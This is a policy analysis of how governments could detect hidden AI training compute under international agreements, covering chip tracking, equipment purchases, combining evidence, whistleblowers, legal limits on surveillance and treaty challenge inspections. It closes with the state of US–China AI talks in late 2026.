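The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed making location checks mandatory for exported chips. At the end of October 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) still described such checks as an option that US policymakers increasingly favoured, not as a requirement in force. Export rules would in any case not cover chips that stay in the United States, where 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone since 2022, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

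### Transformers, chillers and optical parts

A developer who obtained chips secretly would still have to buy the equipment that goes with them. The numbers below are rough estimates for the 40 MW example, assuming two or three optical modules per chip. These modules turn electrical signals into light for the fibres that connect the servers.

| Equipment | Approximate number | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|
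| Transformers of 2 megavolt-amperes | 20 | Factories, hospitals, electricity companies |
| Gas turbines of 25 MW, if the site makes its own power | 2 | Power stations, oil and gas companies |
| Chillers of 300 tons | 40 | Hospitals, hotels, universities |
| Fast optical modules | 58,000 to 87,000 | Other data centres, telephone companies |

Optical modules are the most specific clue, because few buildings other than large data centres need tens of thousands of the fastest kind. Transformers and turbines are much less specific, but large ones often take more than a year to deliver, so manufacturers' order books could give a warning well before training began. Delivery addresses are also useful, because heavy equipment usually goes straight to the site, whereas a smuggler can carry chips through several countries.

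Purchases of power and cooling equipment have received little attention in treaty proposals. The policies that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from eight proposals include controls on chips and chipmaking machines, but no category for this equipment. No one seems to have published a test of whether such purchases can reveal an undeclared data centre.

One proposal would adapt anti-money-laundering methods. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and a government office looks for connections between the reports. Police can do much the same with reports on explosives precursors. For AI, a similar office would link company registrations, customs records, building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. It would look for new companies with hidden owners and for large orders split among several buyers.

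Suppose 5,000 organisations in a region each buy enough transformers for 40 MW in a year. If 2% of them also buy 40 large chillers, 100 remain, and if a tenth of those also buy tens of thousands of optical modules, ten remain. Investigators could visit all ten. But if a developer used a different company for each purchase, none of those companies would appear in more than one set of purchase records, and investigators would miss the developer unless they discovered that the three companies had the same owner.

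The same approach could help with rented chips, which counting hardware cannot reveal. In January 2024 the US government proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. ChinaTalk argues that without such a rule, the government cannot know how much computing Chinese companies rent. A cloud company's records could show which customer rented a particular group of chips for a given 100 days, which is closer to evidence of a training run than a record of who bought the chips.

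## How much computing could all these measurements together still miss?

Investigators would combine several kinds of evidence, because a chip count can show that chips are missing but not where they are, and a satellite image of a suspicious building doesn't show what is inside. How much computing they could still miss depends on whether the measurements fail for different reasons, and on how small a hidden site can be and still matter.

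### What a second test adds

In the earlier example of one hidden site among 100,000 large buildings, a classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate left about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose a second test detects 90% of real sites and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings, and its errors are unrelated to the classifier's. It would cut the false alarms to about ten. Examining sharper images could do the same. A building that both tests flag would then have about an 8% chance of being the hidden site.

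Odds make it easier to see what each test contributes. Before any test, the odds that a given building was the hidden site were 1 to 99,999. A positive result multiplies the odds by the ratio of the test's detection rate to its false-alarm rate. That ratio is 95 for the classifier and 90 for the second test. A positive result from a third independent test as good as the second would raise the odds to nearly 8 to 1, a chance of about 88%.

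But each test misses some real sites. Investigators who required positives on all three tests would miss 23% of hidden sites. If they acted on any single positive, they would miss only one in 2,000 but would have to visit nearly 3,000 buildings with no hidden site. Ranking buildings by their combined odds from all three tests would work better, because one negative result would not rule a building out.

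The 8% figure also assumes that a hidden site exists. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the region contains one, the figure falls below 1%. A chip count that revealed a credible shortfall of tens of thousands of chips in the region would make a hidden site more likely, and so make every alarm more believable.

### Measurements that fail together

Electricity records and cooling equipment are not independent tests, because a factory with a large, steady electrical load probably has big chillers too. Suppose a search of electricity records wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings but half of those that the classifier has already mistaken for data centres. About 500 false alarms would remain, instead of the ten expected if the tests were independent, and a building with two positive results would have a 0.17% chance of being the hidden site.

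A training run that escapes one physical search is also more likely to escape the others, because more efficient chips reduce a site's electricity demand, heat, water use and exhaust together. Spreading a run over many small sites weakens every physical signal. But it also makes the run more expensive, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that the extra staff would make such a run hard to keep secret.

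Other kinds of evidence do not depend on power or heat:

| Evidence | What it depends on | Other explanations for a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment, thermal images | Heat | Factories, cold stores, hospitals |
| Electricity records | Power use | Factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| Exhaust and water use | Power generation and cooling | Power stations, refineries |
| Chip counts | Sales, customs and inventory records | Broken or stored chips, counting errors |
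| Informants | People who know about the site and will talk | Mistakes, grudges, invented stories |
| Intercepted communications | Messages about the site | Lawful or unrelated projects |

Customs records and employee reports are far more useful as a second test than another measurement of heat, because an ordinary roof does not make a customs record less accurate and a factory's chillers do not make an employee more likely to report a secret data centre.

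*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its approach on this principle. It proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence of compliance by itself. The layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network links between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images and public information as less robust supplements.

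Baker and colleagues' proposal covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so it does not try to catch the smallest runs in the treaty proposals. Network taps and power sensors also have to be installed at sites inspectors already know about, so detecting an unknown site would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The researchers consider these the most readily available layers of verification, and expect a cheater could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

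If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 87.5%. If all three depended on the same few employees revealing what they knew, the combined chance could be little better than 50%.

### How many people have to keep quiet

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and point to strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A simple model shows why both matter. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting the site within a year, then:

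chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 200 people has a 1% chance of reporting the site within a year, the chance of exposure in that year is 87%. With 50 people, it is about 40%. If the organisers chose staff so carefully that each had only a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance with 200 people would be 18%. These individual chances are invented, and real employees influence one another, so the model can't be used to predict how long a particular site would stay secret.

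Informants are not fully independent of physical measurements, because a small site is harder to find both from its heat and from its staff. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less public attention.

If a tip correctly narrows the search to 20 buildings, a single positive result from the classifier in the example would be right about 83% of the time. If the tip had only a 50% chance of being true, the figure would be about 71%.

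*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical intelligence cheap and fills it with noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate. Informants inside a secret AI project could therefore become more valuable but harder to meet safely.

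### From 10,000 chips to a million

Published views on how much computing could stay hidden differ by a factor of 100. The assumptions of the earlier sizing example show what each amount could do:

| Hidden capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power with cooling | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3.5×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 | Koopmanschap and Barten: mostly detectable if nobody hides it |
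| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3.5×10^26 | 1.3×10^27 | Koopmanschap and Barten: difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 500,000 | 700 MW | 1.7×10^27 | 6.3×10^27 | Covert project in *AI 2040: Plan A* |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 MW | 3.5×10^27 | 1.3×10^28 | Koopmanschap and Barten: rough upper limit |

The most confident view, which appears in *AI 2040: Plan A*, is that sites big enough to compete with the leading developers are too large to hide. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published this scenario in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down and inspect each other's data centres. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

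In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says that most AI chips are in data centres that use entire power stations' worth of electricity and are "hard to hide". Investigators could trace most of the rest through chip companies' records. Alexander reports the project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

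In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project similarly estimates that about 99% of the computing useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies. His estimate supports the claim that governments could get most computing declared, but it is weaker evidence that they could find a site whose owner refused to declare it. Even the best public map covers less than half of the world's capacity, and it mostly shows sites that nobody tried to hide.

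Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They find that most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody is hiding them. They cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they acknowledge that they have not studied concealment closely.

This range lies between two proposed limits on computing capacity. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above about 10,000 H100s, while Aguirre's absolute limit of 10^20 operations per second equals about 100,000 H100s. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, a determined cheater might exceed the stricter limit several times over without being found, but exceeding Aguirre's would be much riskier. Both proposals also require licences for far smaller clusters, of about 100 H100s under Miotti and colleagues' plan and 1,000 under Aguirre's. Physical searches would be of little use at those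 sizes.

*Plan A* assumes that a covert project obtains about 500,000 H100-equivalents, five times the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. Even at the efficiency of Colossus 2, these would need about 425 MW before cooling. The scenario includes the covert project to test whether the agreement could survive cheating. *Plan A* says that a project of this size would very likely be detected, which fits the claim that large sites are hard to hide.

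They are less certain about how much computing a cheater could obtain. They estimate with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. The 500,000 in the scenario is a third of that median, so it is not a worst case.

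The best-supported estimate is that these measurements together could still miss 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents at a single site, although there is little direct evidence for this range. Hiding half a million in one place would require concealing a power supply several times larger than those of most sites where the physical methods already work. The total hidden across many owners could be larger, and a physical search would give little idea of its size.

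### How dangerous would a hidden site be?

Part of the disagreement is about how much computing a dangerous model needs. The treaty proposals prohibit training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the sizing example's assumptions, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the lowest limit in about three days but would need nearly eight years to reach the highest.

Further training of an existing model could require much less computing than training a new one. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that Scher and colleagues would also prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a finished model. 29 H100s could reach that limit in 100 days, and satellite or electricity searches could not be expected to find them.

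Kokotajlo's main argument is that the covert project would be much slower than the visible ones. In *Plan A*, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The visible projects would therefore have about 200 times as much computing as the covert one. If progress were proportional to computing, the covert project would need a year to do what the visible projects could do in less than two days.

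In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the large visible projects to get there in a few months. Anyone worried about small clusters should therefore worry even more about what the largest data centres could do without an agreement. If progress instead depends heavily on computing, a small covert project is less of a threat and an agreement is easier to enforce.

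The argument is persuasive about who would win a race, but it depends on the visible projects continuing. If an agreement stopped them, a hidden project would have no faster rival. The AI Futures Project accepts this point in discussing a proposal to dismantle the chip industry. It argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under *Plan A* but might gain a great deal during a long halt. The proposal's supporter guessed that espionage was more than 70% likely to uncover such a project.

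In either case, the threat depends on how long the hidden computing is used. Kokotajlo claims only that the leftover computing would be too small to pose much of a threat for a couple of years, and accepts that it could do a great deal over decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculated that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

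### Falling requirements

The size of a dangerous hidden site is likely to shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten identify two reasons: better algorithms reduce the computing that a given ability requires, and better chips fit the same computing into a smaller building. They do not estimate how fast this is happening. If the requirement keeps halving at a steady rate, the wait before a hidden site could meet it with one year of computing is:

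waiting time = halving time × log₂(FLOP needed today ÷ FLOP the site can perform in a year)

Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^28 FLOP today:

| Hidden capacity (H100-equivalents) | Wait if the requirement halves every year | Wait if it halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 100,000 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 500,000 | 8 months | 16 months |

The run itself would then take a year. The starting requirement and halving times are illustrative, but they show that a site too small to matter when an agreement begins could matter before it ends.

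Hidden chips also wear out. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion suggested that most fail after about five years of use. If a site lost a fifth of its chips every year and could not replace them, about a third would remain after five years. But if the amount of computing it needed halved every year, that amount would fall 32-fold over the same period. The site's computing would still grow about tenfold relative to what it needed.

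*Plan A* tries to slow this decline by letting AI improve mainly through more computing instead of better algorithms. A covert project can copy an algorithm but not a large stock of chips. The plan would also make companies publish their research, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to invest less in new algorithms that rivals can use immediately. A critic in the same discussion replied that open publication could spread an algorithm efficient enough to run dangerous AI on modest hardware.

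Nobody in this debate claims that detection will work indefinitely. According to Astral Codex Ten, once "academic-grade hardware" is enough to train a dangerous model, countries that do not trust each other can no longer make a reliable agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few suitable computers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computing capacity to fail before the monitoring of known chips does.

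### Why the first count matters

Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips rather than search for secret data centres. They expect such sites to be hard to find, and advances in training across several locations make any single building less important. Chips are also more closely tied to AI than buildings are, and they come from a few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres, but would first locate as many chips as possible through declarations, inspections and factory records. Inspectors would then use cameras or security features in the chips to check that none had moved.

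If this worked perfectly, nobody could add new chips to a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that investigators would then need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. However, any capacity they missed would remain a risk, and the estimates are weakest for this missed capacity.

The smuggling figures suggest that the AI Futures Project may be optimistic. By Epoch AI's median estimate, chips smuggled into China make up roughly a third of China's computing and about 3% of the world's stock, twice the 1.5% that *Plan A* expects investigators to miss. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because smuggled chips could still be declared. Many went to ordinary companies, and a Chinese government that joined an agreement could order those companies to declare them, though a government that intended to cheat could leave them out of its declaration.

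The number of chips missed also depends on when the first count takes place. If investigators missed 1.5% of all chips, they would have missed about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and about 630,000 in the autumn of 2026. They would miss 3 million of the 200 million that *Plan A* assumes for 2029. The visible projects would grow at the same rate, so the covert project would be no closer to overtaking them. But it could reach any fixed amount of training computing in about a tenth of the time it would have needed if the count had taken place at the end of 2025.

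## Who may take the measurements, and what follows a positive reading?

Most measurements that could expose a hidden training run require someone's permission. Anyone may photograph a data centre from orbit, but inspectors have to enter the building to read a chip's serial number.

### From orbit to the server room

| Evidence | To collect it in another country | To collect it at home |
|---|---|---|
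| Satellite images, including thermal ones | No permission | No permission |
| Thermal images and air samples from aircraft | Consent to fly over | Privacy law may apply, above all near homes |
| Electricity, customs and sales records | The state's cooperation, or espionage | An order to the company that holds them |
| Swipes, meters on site, chip logs | A right of entry under a treaty | The owner's consent, a warrant or an inspection law |

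A country cannot veto satellites passing above it, but it can refuse aircraft, because the 1944 Chicago Convention gives each state control of its own airspace. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly over one another with agreed sensors, including infrared sensors with a resolution of 50 cm. But China never joined, the United States left in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without the suspect's approval. This partly relies on espionage, since they suggest spies could obtain the grid data. A government investigating a company on its own soil can order the utility to hand over the data.

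A government can use its police, customs and courts to investigate a company that doesn't report a training run, but in a secret state project the suspect is the government that controls those institutions. It can keep inspectors out, jail employees who talk and make the utility falsify its records. Other governments then have only satellites, spies, defectors and whatever access the suspect has accepted by treaty. A company can have the same protection if its host government chooses not to investigate.

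### Thermal cameras and electricity bills

In 1992, federal agents in Oregon suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under lamps at home. From a car across the street, they pointed a thermal camera at the house and saw that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. They used that image, along with tips and electricity bills, to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search. Under that ruling, police generally need a warrant to use a device that is not in general public use if it reveals details of a home that they could otherwise learn only by going in.

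The *Kyllo* ruling probably does not protect a large data centre. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph an 8-square-kilometre chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant, after Dow had refused its inspectors a second visit. The *Kyllo* majority distinguished *Dow* because an industrial complex lacks the special protection of a home. In *Dow*, the Court did warn that using highly sophisticated equipment unavailable to the public, such as satellite technology, might require a warrant, but companies now sell thermal satellite images, which weakens that objection. In the United States, a run on three chips in someone's house would have *Kyllo*'s full protection. It would have less protection in Canada, where the Supreme Court allowed police to scan a home from an aircraft without a warrant in *R. v. Tessling* (2004).

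American courts have generally let investigators obtain electricity records without a search warrant, because the customer has already shared the information with the utility. A subpoena, which requires much less evidence, is usually enough. More detailed readings may need a stronger justification. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that reading home meters every 15 minutes was a search, since the data could reveal what people did indoors. It allowed the practice because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. Kimpson and colleagues designed a test to recognise training, and it needs at least two readings a second, which is 1,800 times the rate of the Naperville meters. Businesses have weaker privacy rights than households, but how those rights apply to such detailed readings seems unsettled.

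Suspicious records alone do not give inspectors a right to enter. In 2010 British Columbia's appeal court ruled that inspectors needed a warrant to enter homes under the province's scheme for finding cannabis farms through electricity use. US law is more flexible about workplaces. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but a judge can grant one under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence against that business.

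The suspicions that satellite searches produce, such as the 0.1% chance in the earlier example, are far too weak for a criminal search warrant. A legislature could instead let inspectors visit every unregistered site that draws more than 10 MW.

### What regulators can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model through its interface or source code, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider, including for withholding information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it first has to know which provider to ask, and the Act's articles on general-purpose models give it no right to enter a data centre.

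California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which also protects employees who report serious dangers. The law does not require anyone to search for unreported training runs, and no authority elsewhere appears to have that job. Investigators might still find such a run while looking into another offence, such as chip smuggling or electricity theft.

### From a suspicion to a challenge inspection

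A country usually needs a treaty to have the right to enter a site in another country. Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. These are visits at short notice to a site suspected of a breach.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country that suspects another of a violation can ask it to explain. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take its information to the treaty's Executive Council and request an inspection. Once the council agrees, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the accuser must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 of these challenge inspections a year.

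A day's notice is probably short enough to catch hidden chips. The 29,000 H100s in the example run would fill about 3,600 servers weighing around 130 kg each, so the operator would have to remove about 470 tonnes of equipment while foreign officials searched the lorries. The operator could remove evidence of the run itself much faster. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on one 2-terabyte drive, and the logs could be deleted in minutes.

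The bigger obstacle is getting the council to agree. It would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its own council vote against it within 12 hours, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Wide-area sampling for hidden nuclear plants faces a similar obstacle at the IAEA's board.

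The limit of 20 inspections also determines how good the outside evidence has to be. In the earlier search of 100,000 buildings, two independent tests left about 11 suspect buildings, and inspectors could visit them all. When the two tests tended to be wrong about the same buildings, about 500 remained. Twenty visits would then have about a 3% chance of reaching the hidden site.

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also lets countries sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities as a last resort. They need credible evidence but no prior inspection, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. A false alarm could therefore lead countries to destroy a lawful site. The Al-Shifa strike, with its disputed soil sample, illustrates this risk.

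In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues put more of the burden on the country under scrutiny. They argue that outsiders can see the broad shape of its computing and power infrastructure but cannot reliably learn what its computers are doing, so the country would have to demonstrate its own compliance. One scheme would install special verification hardware in data centres and send the evidence for confidential analysis to a separate data centre that both sides had checked. This scheme suits declared sites but would not help find secret ones. They consider rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today but expect five years of serious effort to change that.

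### What inspectors could learn inside

Inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with a declared inventory, look for tampering, and read the chips' activity logs and the developer's training records. They could then determine, for example, whether a site carried out one run of 10^26 FLOP or five smaller ones, which they could not do with a power meter. But such inspections depend on honest records. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs and concealed hardware as ways to defeat an inspection, and think that detecting unauthorised training would probably require chips that keep activity logs.

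Scher and colleagues also propose that inspectors rerun parts of the declared work to check whether the results match. If an operator had falsified 5% of its declarations, rerunning 60 chosen at random would expose at least one false declaration about 95% of the time. An undeclared site would have no declarations to check, so inspectors would have to work from the hardware, any surviving files and interviews with staff.

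Inspecting data centres during construction could prevent some of this. Baker and colleagues suggest such inspections to make sure that nobody builds hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Nuclear inspectors already check plant designs in this way.

### Why owners fear inspections

The information that proves compliance can also be valuable to a rival. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes at the same time. Someone checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Even summary data can reveal a lot when combined with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected country also has to consider what better AI might later extract from data the inspectors keep.

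Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected side verify what the inspectors collected and kept. Nobody has shown that these measures would work against a determined state.

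Inspectors would need to see less to check some rules. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a site had only slow cables without looking at the work its chips were doing. The draft treaty also allows lighter access at sensitive military and intelligence sites. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but a government could also hide a training run most easily at those sites.

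### Where talks stand in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but neither has publicly agreed to let the other check anything. In September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. A government might use the channel to ask about a suspicious site, but the announced terms would not oblige the other side to answer.

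Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work. That same week the US Commerce Department, which did not need China's consent, tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

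Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the call has no deadlines and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before passing its own AI law. One of the four aims in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. This is the closest of the current proposals to verification, but it concerns known developers and does not mention searching for undeclared computing.

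### How many inspections are enough?

Governments had a similar argument about nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a complete test ban would require inspectors to visit some of the doubtful sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

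A simple calculation shows why science could not settle the matter. Suppose a country has 100 doubtful tremors a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would catch at least one test about 14% of the time, and seven would do so about 31% of the time. Whether either figure is high enough to deter cheating depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose:

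chance of detection needed = gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + loss if caught)

A 10% chance of detection is enough, and three inspections suffice, if the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, but if the two are equal, the chance has to exceed 50% and even seven inspections are too few. Governments can therefore agree on the seismology and still want different numbers of inspections, because they disagree about the value of cheating or how severely they would punish it.

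Opponents of the test ban also emphasized a real technical weakness, which was that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects the same dispute over limits on AI training, with opponents treating every imaginable way of hiding a run as proof that no agreement can work.

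Joint experiments could narrow that dispute. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley wants similar trials for AI in much shorter cycles, before governments settle into fixed positions. The trials could measure how often a method finds a hidden run and how much it reveals about lawful work. Governments would still have to decide how large an undetected run they could tolerate.
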